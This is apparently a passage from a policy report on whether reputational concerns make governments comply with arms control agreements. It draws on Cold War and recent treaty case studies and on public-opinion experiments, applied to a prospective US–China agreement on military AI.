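On 23 October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that a radar station in Siberia broke an arms treaty with the United States. Nine months later he assured the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, although it was running a large programme to develop them in breach of another treaty. The Soviet government gave up one breach and kept lying about the other, even though it was dealing with the same rival both times. Soviet officials left internal papers on both breaches, so some of their reasons are known.

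### The germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or keeping germ weapons. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, so signing added little to its existing commitments. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed.

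Moscow had little reason to fear exposure. The two superpowers had removed on-site inspections from the British draft of the convention, and much of the Soviet work went on inside Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian organisation. By 1990 the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and had tested 13 agents, and its reserve factories could have started making thousands of tons within a year of an order. It is less clear what the Soviet military gained. It could not deliver the weapons to any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

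Western governments became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme.

President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their officials then pressed Moscow to close the programme up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg reports that they had no success. They complained in private, and on 31 July 1991 Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the START treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. If breaking one arms agreement prevents a state from getting the next one, Moscow should have lost START. Bush presumably thought that cutting missiles and supporting Gorbachev mattered more than punishing him.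 START also had its own inspections, so the United States did not have to rely on Gorbachev's word about missiles.

Concern for reputation led Soviet officials to prolong their lie about biological weapons. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) documents an exchange from January 1990, when the foreign ministry proposed telling the West slightly more about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that sharing information with the Americans would contradict everything Moscow had said about never having such weapons. The foreign ministry backed down the next day. A government that has denied a breach for years must also admit to the false denials when it confesses, so confessing damages its reputation more the longer it waits. Fear of a bad reputation might prevent a first breach, but in this case it made an existing breach harder to end.

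Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to abolish it. But he left the officials who had run it in their posts, and talks on opening the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. American and European funding to convert the civilian sites to peaceful work gave outsiders access to them, but the three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

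### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. Large radars took longer to build than any other part of such a defence, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery" of each country and facing outward. The Soviet Union put one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, facing northeast across its own territory.

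The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar at a site the ABM Treaty prohibited mainly to save money. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the American arms control expert Michael Krepon, draws on the account of two former Soviet officials. A permitted site, such as Norilsk in the Arctic, had harsh weather and no infrastructure for the work. The radar's military value was modest. Podvig's *Russian Early-Warning System* points out that the only American missiles that could exploit the gap the radar was meant to close were on submarines in the Pacific, and they were poorly suited to destroying Soviet forces in a surprise attack.

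The Soviet Union could not hide a radar 30 storeys high, and American satellites spotted it in 1983. Moscow claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, but Soviet officials knew this was false. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), who worked on defence for the party's Central Committee, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty.

American officials disagreed about what the breach meant. Hardliners saw it as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that the CIA had concluded in June 1986 that Moscow chose the site for its transport links and lower cost, but kept that report secret until 2000. The hardliners reacted as Mercer would expect, but the CIA's analysts correctly attributed the breach to circumstances.

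The Krasnoyarsk radar damaged Moscow's reputation. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* called it a symbol, for many Americans, of Soviet cheating, and noted that the Reagan administration often gave it as one reason for abandoning SALT II, an earlier nuclear arms agreement. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, also criticised the radar in print. The United States then refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until Moscow took the radar down.

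Moscow spent two years trying to get something in return for dismantling the radar. In October 1987 Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz replied that only dismantling would do. A month later, Shevardnadze and other senior Soviet officials signed a memo, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), that proposed, as a last resort, dismantling the equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the treaty for ten years. The Soviet government later made a similar offer publicly, and the Americans rejected it. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the radar had become a matter of "face", with Washington determined to extract an admission and Moscow equally determined not to give one. In September 1989 Gorbachev finally agreed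 to dismantle the radar without conditions. Work began the next spring, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) described it as a bid to clear the way for the new treaty.

Gorbachev wanted a treaty, and Washington made dismantling the radar a condition of signing one. That bargaining leverage could have worked even if nobody had cared whether Moscow was honest, so the case is not clear evidence that reputation supports compliance.

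The American terms do suggest some distrust, though. Nitze and Timbie wanted the Soviets to destroy the buildings that held the antennas as well as the antennas, according to their September 1988 memo to Shultz, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. If the buildings had remained, Moscow could have rebuilt the radar faster than the treaty's negotiators had intended. A government that expected further cheating, rather than one that only wanted a concession, would have needed this condition.

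### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia in 2013 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and made the accusation public in 2014. American intelligence officials later explained that Russia had fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-distance tests from a fixed launcher for some other kinds of missile. Together, the two sets of tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia said that the missile, the 9M729, could fly only 480 kilometres.

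The rule set a clear numerical limit, but outsiders could not check the facts because the American evidence was secret, so many had to decide which government to believe. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the missile at their country, in one case over a distance of more than 1,200 kilometres.

Krepon speculates that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away. The Soviet general staff had resented the treaty, particularly the loss of missiles in Asia that it considered part of its defence against China. Russian leaders also complained for years that their neighbours could build weapons that Russia could not.

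The United States restricted exports to two Russian companies in 2017 and began research on a similar missile. NATO formally backed the accusation in December 2018. Russia deployed more of the missiles anyway. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. American officials wanted to leave partly because of the Russian breach and partly because of China, which had many such missiles and had never been covered by the treaty. Krepon thought that Donald Trump's willingness to withdraw helped Russia by spreading the blame.

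Soon afterwards Vladimir Putin proposed that neither side deploy these missiles in Europe. NATO said this was not credible, since Russia had already deployed some. A government that had broken a promise lost a deal, as Keohane's theory predicts. But the proposal would have left the existing Russian missiles in place, so NATO had good reason to refuse it whoever had made it.

The strongest evidence that the breach did not end U.S. willingness to keep treaties with Russia is that in February 2021 the United States agreed to a five-year extension of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Putin was still in power and the 9M729 was still deployed. Washington thought Russia had broken one nuclear treaty but still wanted the other, which included inspections and data exchanges.

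### Leaving the Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted close inspection, and the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. President Trump thought the deal was too weak because its main limits would expire and it did not cover missiles. On 8 May 2018 he announced on television that the United States was leaving and would reimpose sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

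American lawyers could call the US exit from the Iran nuclear deal a withdrawal from a political understanding that was not legally binding. Iran and many others called it a breach, because the deal had no exit clause and the United States had promised not to reimpose sanctions while Iran complied.

The withdrawal had few immediate consequences for the United States. European governments objected and tried to protect their companies' trade with Iran, but most large companies left anyway because they feared losing access to the American market. North Korea's Kim Jong Un, who had as much reason as anyone to worry about American promises, met Trump in Singapore five weeks later. Iran kept to the limits for about a year before exceeding them.

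The clearest sign of a reputation cost came when Joe Biden tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022, and Iran sought protection against another American withdrawal. It demanded a guarantee that the next president would not leave, which Biden could not give because he could not bind his successor. Iran's foreign minister suggested that Congress should at least make a political statement of support. Iran also reportedly wanted to store its newer centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, so that it could restart quickly if the Americans left.

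Iran also had a practical reason for the demand. Lifting sanctions helps Iran only if companies invest, and a company deciding whether to build a factory would have asked whether sanctions might return in 2025. Investors' doubts therefore made the American offer worth less to Iran, whatever its leaders thought of American honesty.

By then Iran had also elected a more hardline president and learned to run better centrifuges, which improved its bargaining position. The two sides also disagreed about an investigation into undeclared nuclear material and about the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as terrorists. The talks might have failed over these issues even if Trump had stayed in the deal. Iran negotiated with Trump himself in 2025, so his record did not prevent talks. Israel attacked Iran that June while the talks were under way, and the United States then bombed Iranian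 nuclear sites. Any later Iranian distrust could come from the bombing as much as from the broken deal.

### The pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The promise still allowed ordinary espionage, so whether a theft broke it depended on the purpose, which investigators can rarely determine, although they can often tell what a hacker took. For example, a Chinese officer who stole the design of a jet engine would break the promise if he passed it to an aircraft manufacturer for commercial use, but arguably not if he wanted it for the air force.

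The security company FireEye studied intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It counted more than 60 successful intrusions in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. Such a large decline is rarely measured for a promise about secret conduct. But FireEye saw the decline begin in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, and most of it came too early for the pledge to explain.

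There are several explanations. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, which embarrassed Beijing and showed that American investigators could identify individual hackers. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, and may have wanted to stop officers from hacking for private profit. In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the Obama administration signalled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate, and the pledge followed.

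Intrusions may also have fallen less than they appeared to. If China moved the work from easily detected military units to more careful intelligence officers, security companies would have found fewer intrusions even if the actual number had not changed. Later American charges support this explanation to some extent. In December 2018, prosecutors accused two men of working with China's Ministry of State Security in a years-long hacking campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries. American officials said this violated the 2015 pledge, which China denied.

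If Beijing mainly feared sanctions, hacking should have revived once sanctions and tariffs were coming anyway. If it mainly feared damage to its reputation, it should have kept its promise after the trade war began, because other governments were still watching. The charges fit the first prediction better, and a senior National Security Agency official said in late 2018 that China was well outside the agreement. However, much of the activity described in the charges began before the trade war, and a government whose reputation in Washington was already poor had less reputation to lose there.

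### How the cases compare

| Case | Could others see it? | Was the rule clear? | Expected gain | Other pressures | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Hardly, until a defection | Yes on weapons, less so on research | Large in Soviet eyes, doubtful in practice | Few at first, aid later | Partly, and late |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes, from space | Yes | Small | A new arms treaty withheld | Yes, after six years |
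| Russian INF missile | Only by intelligence services | Yes, but the facts were disputed | Considerable | Export limits, a rival missile | No |
| US exit from Iran deal | Yes, announced on television | Disputed | Freedom to apply sanctions | Iranian nuclear expansion | No |
| Chinese commercial hacking | Sometimes | No, because purpose mattered | Large | Charges and threatened sanctions | Partly, perhaps for a time |

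The condition taken from Keohane explains the pattern better than visibility does. In all five cases the other side eventually learned of the conduct, yet in three of them it largely continued. Moscow gave up the breach that gained it least, when doing so would help it win a treaty it wanted badly. Even then, the Soviet leadership took six years and tried every less drastic remedy first.

None of these cases isolates the effect of reputation. Wherever conduct clearly changed, someone had also threatened a penalty or offered a reward. The case closest to reproach alone was the private pressure on Gorbachev over germ weapons, which achieved little. But it is a poor test, because Bush and Thatcher kept their complaints quiet, and most of the world could not think less of the Soviet government for a programme it did not know about. A public campaign might have done more, but it might also have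 weakened Gorbachev and strengthened the generals who wanted to keep the programme.

The cases do show that reputation affected terms. Nitze and Timbie wanted the radar buildings destroyed, and Iran wanted guarantees and wanted its centrifuges stored. These cases match Takei's survey, in which distrust did not end cooperation.

The five cases are famous for going wrong, so they cannot show how often reputation prevents a breach. They are better evidence of whether reputation can end a breach that has already begun, and that evidence is discouraging.

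### Why a government might leave instead of cheating

When the United States wanted to build missile defences that the ABM Treaty forbade, it gave six months' notice and withdrew. It also gave notice before leaving the INF Treaty. If reputation did not matter, a government that wanted a forbidden weapon might do better to build it in secret while its rival was still bound.

A numerical example shows how much a government can give up by withdrawing from a treaty instead of cheating. Suppose it gains 4 a year from having a weapon and loses 3 a year if its rival has the same weapon. If it cheats, it gains 4 a year until the rival finds out and builds its own, and 1 a year after that. If it withdraws with six months' notice, both sides build openly once the notice expires, and it gains only 1 a year from then on. Over four years, cheating that stays hidden for two years yields 10, while withdrawal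 yields 3.5. A government that withdraws anyway gives up 6.5, perhaps because it fears that getting caught would damage its reputation.

But if the rival would discover the weapon after a month, cheating is worth only about 4.25, and the government gives up less than 1 by withdrawing instead. Even a government that cares very little about its reputation would then prefer to withdraw. Withdrawal is therefore good evidence of concern for reputation only when the government could have kept a breach secret for a long time.

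The American withdrawals mostly fail this test. A national missile defence needs large construction sites and budgets approved by Congress, and the United States announced its plans to build one. Sanctions on Iran could not work in secret, because foreign banks had to know about them. The INF case is somewhat better, since a country can hide a missile programme for a while, as Russia did. But the United States wanted its allies in Asia and Europe to know about its new missiles, and it probably could not have kept a secret programme from Congress and the press. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended.

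The Soviet Union kept its germ weapons secret, and they were easy to hide. This fits the simple view that governments cheat when they can get away with it and withdraw when they can't. Reputation may also have mattered, since a government that didn't care about it would have less need for cover stories. But cover stories also keep a rival from arming, so they are only weak evidence that a government cares about its reputation.

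Better evidence comes from how partners react. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Putin called this a mistake, but signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads with Bush the following May, before the notice period had expired. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, a much smaller departure from the same treaty, held up an agreement for years. This suggests that governments resent a secret breach more than an open exit. The comparison is rough, however, because Russia in 2002 was weak and wanted good relations with Washington, while the United States in the 1980s was under less pressure to reach a deal.

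Exit clauses can also make leaving look respectable. In a survey of terms that an AI agreement might borrow, Finke (2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*) notes that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the ABM Treaty both required a departing state to name the extraordinary events that had caused it to leave. Giving a reason is easy, however, and does not always make the exit look legitimate. The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty as legitimate. North Korea had broken the treaty before announcing its withdrawal, so the exit clause did not restore its reputation.

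### The end of New START

In February 2023, Russia suspended its compliance with New START, a middle course between breach and withdrawal. The treaty capped Russia and the United States at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia refused inspections, blaming Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Biden administration also kept to them, though it took some countermeasures. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that some critics were by then calling the agreement a "zombie" because nobody could verify it on the ground.

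Putin chose not to use the treaty's exit clause. He may have wanted to look more responsible than a leader who had withdrawn from the last nuclear treaty. But he also had a good military reason to stop short of formal withdrawal, which would have freed the United States to load more warheads onto its missiles.

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep its limits for another year without verification, and Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea. The United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said that it "is being grossly violated" (DW, 2026). He wanted a new treaty instead, and his officials wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal, but China refused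 to join disarmament talks at that stage.

Trump broke no promise by letting the treaty expire, since expiry is neither breach nor withdrawal. A government that cares only about its formal record could do the same with any agreement that has an end date, though partners may still draw conclusions about that government's reliability. Russia had offered to continue and got no answer, so Russian officials could blame the United States for the treaty's end even though Russia had stopped the inspections three years earlier.

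The limits did not disappear at once. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect them as long as the United States did. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged that Washington had not officially announced any increase in warheads, but said the United States had confirmed it was ready to use its reserve capacity (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026)). Without inspectors, outsiders have less information than they did before 2023.

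If the United States has stayed within the old limits, a reputation for keeping promises cannot be the reason, because it had made no promise to break. Fear of the Russian response explains it better. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators in February that Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles very quickly if the United States began to expand. Lavrov's condition relied on the same threat. This is the kind of mutual restraint that Goldsmith and Posner describe. It can work well for weapons that both sides can count, at least roughly, from space.

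Talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that their statement included no steps towards limits on weapons. However, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This may signal a change in China's position, or it may just have been tact towards his guests.

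Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration also gives no date for the dialogue, so a government that never attended could say it still planned to.

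## Whether breaking an AI agreement would cost an American president

Tomz's best-known experiments on audience costs concerned presidents who threatened force and then did nothing. A president who broke an AI agreement would be doing something he had promised not to do. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the public punishes that too.

In the summer of 2014, researchers asked 2,226 Americans, recruited online, about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out and then sent troops anyway. Others read that he threatened to send troops and did so. The president who did what he had said had 53% approval, compared with 41% for the one who had promised to stay out. The broken promise lost him 12 points, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 19. In the same survey, an empty threat lost the president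 22 points.

The true penalty for the broken promise may be larger than 12 points. Kertzer and Brutger found that some people dislike a president for making threats at all, and in this comparison the president who kept his word had made one. If making the threat lost him 5 points, the broken promise lost the other president 17.

Respondents forgave a broken promise more easily than an empty threat, perhaps because they were somewhat more likely to assume that a president who went to war after promising to stay out had learned something new. Levy and colleagues also suspect that many took "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". A precise promise on AI would be harder to read that way than the remarks that followed the Shenzhen summit.

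They also found that the disapproval came more from worry that other countries would stop believing American threats and promises than from doubts about the president's competence. This fits poorly with *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, which attributed most of the usual penalty to perceived incompetence.

The political scientist Kai Quek (2017) used a similar design and also found that the public punishes a leader who breaks a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Paolino repeated the Levy experiment in July and August 2021 for *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, they found no penalty for the broken promise. Their respondents still punished the empty threat, so they were evidently paying attention. Takei and Paolino suggest that the penalty may depend on the time and context. The United States was pulling out of Afghanistan at the time, which could have changed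 how people felt about staying out of wars, though that is only a guess. A president who breaks a promise of restraint probably loses some support, but the effect looks fragile.

### The promise or the policy

Chaudoin asked a similar question about trade. In his May and June 2012 survey, people read about a leader's decision on trade barriers, with arguments for and against them. For some respondents, the argument against was that the barriers would break an international agreement. Mentioning the agreement lowered approval of the leader in the sample as a whole, but the drop came from people who had no opinion on trade policy. Those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted much less.

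He gives the example of Kenya, which joined the International Criminal Court in 2005. The court later pursued six Kenyan politicians over violence that followed the 2007 election. In a January 2012 poll, 82% of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy about this, compared with only 44% in the Central region, where some of the accused were popular, even though Kenya had made the same promise on behalf of both regions.

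Few Americans probably have firm views on how much of a targeting decision to leave to software, so by Chaudoin's logic, news of a broken promise might sway more of them than it would on tariffs. This effect could weaken quickly once party leaders took sides and their supporters adopted their views.

The evidence from climate policy is more encouraging. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, surveyed 2,230 Americans in late 2018 about an imagined future. Some read that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%; the rest read that it had refused to join. Everyone then chose between a 25% cut, which would add $32 a month to household energy bills, and an alternative. When the alternative was doing nothing, the pledge raised support for the 25% cut from 64% to 78%. When the alternative was a 10% cut for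 $10 a month, the pledge raised support for the larger cut from 36% to 65%.

When respondents chose between the full cut and doing nothing, the pledge raised support for the full cut by 19 points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats, most of whom already wanted the cut.

The pledge did not always change which option most people preferred. When the full cut would cost households $128 a month, the pledge raised support for it over the cheaper one from 19% to 45%, so most people would still have supported a government that broke its promise.

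Respondents could also spot a breach more easily than usual, because the survey identified which policies would honour the pledge and which would violate it. A president who was breaking an AI agreement would not identify his own policy as a violation.

One result suggests that starting with a modest AI agreement could reduce support for a stricter one. When the government had pledged only a 10% cut, support for the 25% cut over the 10% one was 28%, lower than with no pledge. The smaller pledge seems to have made the smaller cut look sufficient. Similarly, a promise to keep humans in charge of "major" military operations might make people less worried about software running minor ones.

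### A half-kept promise

Governments often keep only part of a promise. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, told 2,884 Americans that the United States had pledged a 25% cut in emissions, and then varied what they said it had done. Only 17% approved when the government did nothing, though some of those who disapproved would have done so without any pledge. A 5% cut, a fifth of what was promised, won 64% approval, only 9 points less than the full cut.

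But approval of the 5% cut fell from 64% to 42% when people also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The criticism made little difference when the government had done nothing or had kept its promise in full. So if foreigners criticise only governments that fall short, approval is about 30 points higher for full compliance than for partial compliance. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

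When the government apologised and promised to do better, the loss fell from 22 points to 8. Telling foreigners to stop meddling did little to reduce it.

A breach of the promise on military AI would probably look more like the 5% cut than like doing nothing. An officer might still approve each strike, but have ten seconds to decide and no way to check why the software had picked the target. Many Americans would give the government credit for keeping an officer involved, unless someone explained why the approval meant so little. China would have every reason to explain this, but people may find a rival's complaint about American weapons easier to dismiss than a complaint about carbon.

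### Excuses that work

Levy and colleagues told some respondents that the president had broken his promise because new information showed that intervention was in American interests, and that military experts agreed. Approval rose from 41% to 51%, which was not statistically different from the 53% for a president who had done what he said. New information helped even more when the president abandoned a threat. His approval was then 65%, 14 points higher than that of a president who had stayed out from the start. In a follow-up survey, either the new intelligence or the experts' agreement alone reduced the penalty.

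A president who broke an AI agreement would almost certainly use this excuse. He could say American intelligence showed that Beijing was already building the systems both sides had given up. The evidence would be secret, so voters would have to decide whether to believe him. Nobody in the experiment contradicted the president, and the excuse should work less well when the opposition says he is lying.

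A president can also reduce the public penalty for backing down by appealing to the national interest. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf 2019) reports an experiment run between Donald Trump's first election and his inauguration. It varied whether the leader who made an empty threat was Trump, Barack Obama or just "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, despite being so divided about him. But both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats accepted this from Trump.

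The result concerns threats, and people answered before Trump had a record in office. Ten years later, few Americans are still undecided about him. His reversal on Syria is closer to a broken promise. He had argued against American air strikes there for years, then ordered them in April 2017. Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald, whom Evers and colleagues cite, reported in the *Washington Post* the next month that his supporters did not care about the reversal, though they may have liked the strikes.

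Party affects how people respond to foreign critics, too. In the climate experiment, criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Tingley and Tomz add that all their effects might have been smaller if they had asked about a named politician, because people would also have judged that politician on many other things.

Trump cannot run for president again, so lost approval would hurt him mainly through Congress, where members of his party might stop voting with him to protect their own seats.

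### What Americans want from AI policy

Polls show broad support for limits on AI. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults. It reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

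Both AI polls predate the summits of 2026, and they measure support for limits, not whether people would punish a president who breaks them. In the Paris experiment, most people wanted the large cut even without a pledge, and some of the others supported it once there was a pledge. The AI polls measure only the support that exists without a pledge.

Support for the limits could still make a breach unpopular, through the kind of pressure Dai described in the case of acid rain. But pollsters did not ask people to choose between safety and an advantage over a rival, and most respondents in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A president who broke an agreement would present the decision as a way to stay ahead, and the polls do not show whether people would care more about safety or about that advantage.

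### A promise to a rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that a public vow not to do so would bind a president much. They write that it is unclear whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States.

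None of the experiments tested how Americans would judge a president who tricked an enemy and came out ahead. In the Levy survey, the president's promise to stay out was made to Americans at least as much as to the invader. The Paris pledge was made to nearly every country, and breaking it would have worsened a problem that most respondents wanted to solve.

Chaudoin's main result gives reason to doubt that breaking an AI agreement would hurt an American president politically. People with strong views on a policy hardly cared that it broke an agreement, and many Americans have strong views about falling behind China.

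Two other findings count against it. People in the Levy survey worried about whether other countries would believe the United States in future, a concern they could have without sympathizing with Beijing. In a follow-up survey, Chaudoin found that the prospect of foreign retaliation turned people against breaking a treaty more than inconsistency did. If China responded to an American breach by deploying the same weapons, the breach would soon seem less beneficial.

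Patell and Guest are therefore probably right about a breach that works, at least until the other side responds, but their argument is weaker for a breach that Beijing discovers and matches within months. Researchers could test this by rerunning the Levy experiment with a promise to limit military AI, made to China in one version and to Britain in the other.

Patell and Guest also suggest that voters may mind a broken promise more if the country has spent money on it. If the United States had paid for inspection equipment and opened its data centres to foreign experts, a president who then broke the agreement would be wasting that effort as well as breaking a promise.

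### Who could expose a breach

Congress has the most power to investigate a president, because it can demand documents, hold hearings and withhold funding. But few of its members would know about the programmes that matter most. Patell and Guest expect that the Pentagon might protect weapons derived from powerful AI as special access programs, the category for its most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for such a program, and then has to inform only the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff members of each defence and intelligence committee.

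The rules for covert action have similar gaps. A president normally has to notify the intelligence committees before an operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can notify only eight congressional leaders, and he can keep the notice that limited beyond 180 days. He can also give no advance notice and report afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed.

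Members of Congress who learn a secret may be able to do little with it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller heard in a classified briefing that the National Security Agency was monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants. He complained in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not consult his staff or outside experts, and he kept a copy in a safe. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. By then George W. Bush had won re-election. He defended the programme as a way to catch terrorists, and Congress later passed a law allowing much of it. A secret breach of a promise to China would probably cause less anger, because the surveillance programme affected Americans directly and raised questions under American law.

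Patell and Guest propose banning waivers for AI-derived programs and narrowing the exceptions for covert action. They also want Congress to have more say before the United States attacks another country, but such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That wording could miss an attack by autonomous systems, which could end within hours and involve no soldiers.

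Some of the people who know about a breach of an AI agreement may work for private companies. In 2018 Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract. They were objecting to the work, not to a broken international promise, but the case shows that engineers can turn a military contract into a public argument. This would be harder in a classified programme, where an engineer who talked to a reporter could lose her clearance and go to prison. Whistleblower laws let her complain to an inspector general or to Congress, but her complaint may end up with the same few members who already know about the breach.

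### Treaty, executive agreement or spoken understanding

A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Before the vote, officials have to explain in hearings what the text means, and senators can cite those explanations if a president later reinterprets it. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed it to test missile defences in space. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the 1972 record and argued that the Senate had approved a stricter treaty. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading. The dispute shows that American politicians will sometimes defend a promise to a rival, since the treaty limited American weapons for the Soviet Union's benefit. But the senators were also defending their own authority over treaties, and many of them disliked the missile defence plan.

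Courts would probably help much less. The Constitution makes treaties part of American law, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some have no force in domestic courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Judges have also avoided disputes over withdrawal. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress to President Jimmy Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by 32 members of the House over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In a case about secret weapons, the government could also argue that the evidence was too sensitive for a court to hear.

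A president can conclude an executive agreement without a Senate vote. The agreement can still bind the country under international law, and the government has to send the text to Congress. But no senator has voted for it, so fewer politicians have a personal reason to defend it. Since 2023 the government has also had to report important non-binding agreements to Congress, except those made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. That exemption could easily cover a promise about military AI.

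The evidence is less clear on whether voters care about legal form. Tingley and Tomz told some respondents that the Paris Agreement had no legal or economic penalties, and this made no difference to their answers. But Chaudoin found that dislike of breaking the law was a stronger reason to oppose a breach than dislike of inconsistency. He also cites a 2008 study by Tomz, in which people were 17 percentage points more likely to oppose an embargo on Burma if they read that it would violate international law. These results are compatible, because people may care whether something is illegal without caring much whether the law can be enforced.

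With a spoken understanding, such as the one Bessent reported from Shenzhen, the opposition has no text or hearing to cite. Congress could change this without China's help by writing the promise into the annual defence bill. A president who then let software order a major operation would break American law, and members of Congress would not have to persuade anyone to care about a promise to Xi.

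## Whether breaking an AI agreement would cost the Chinese leadership

Xi Jinping does not face competitive elections, but a few hundred senior officials and military officers could in principle remove him, and large protests could frighten them into trying. Early audience-cost theorists considered such dangers remote and expected mainly democratic leaders to be able to bind themselves through public commitments. In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that most autocrats could do so too.

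### Who could remove a Chinese leader

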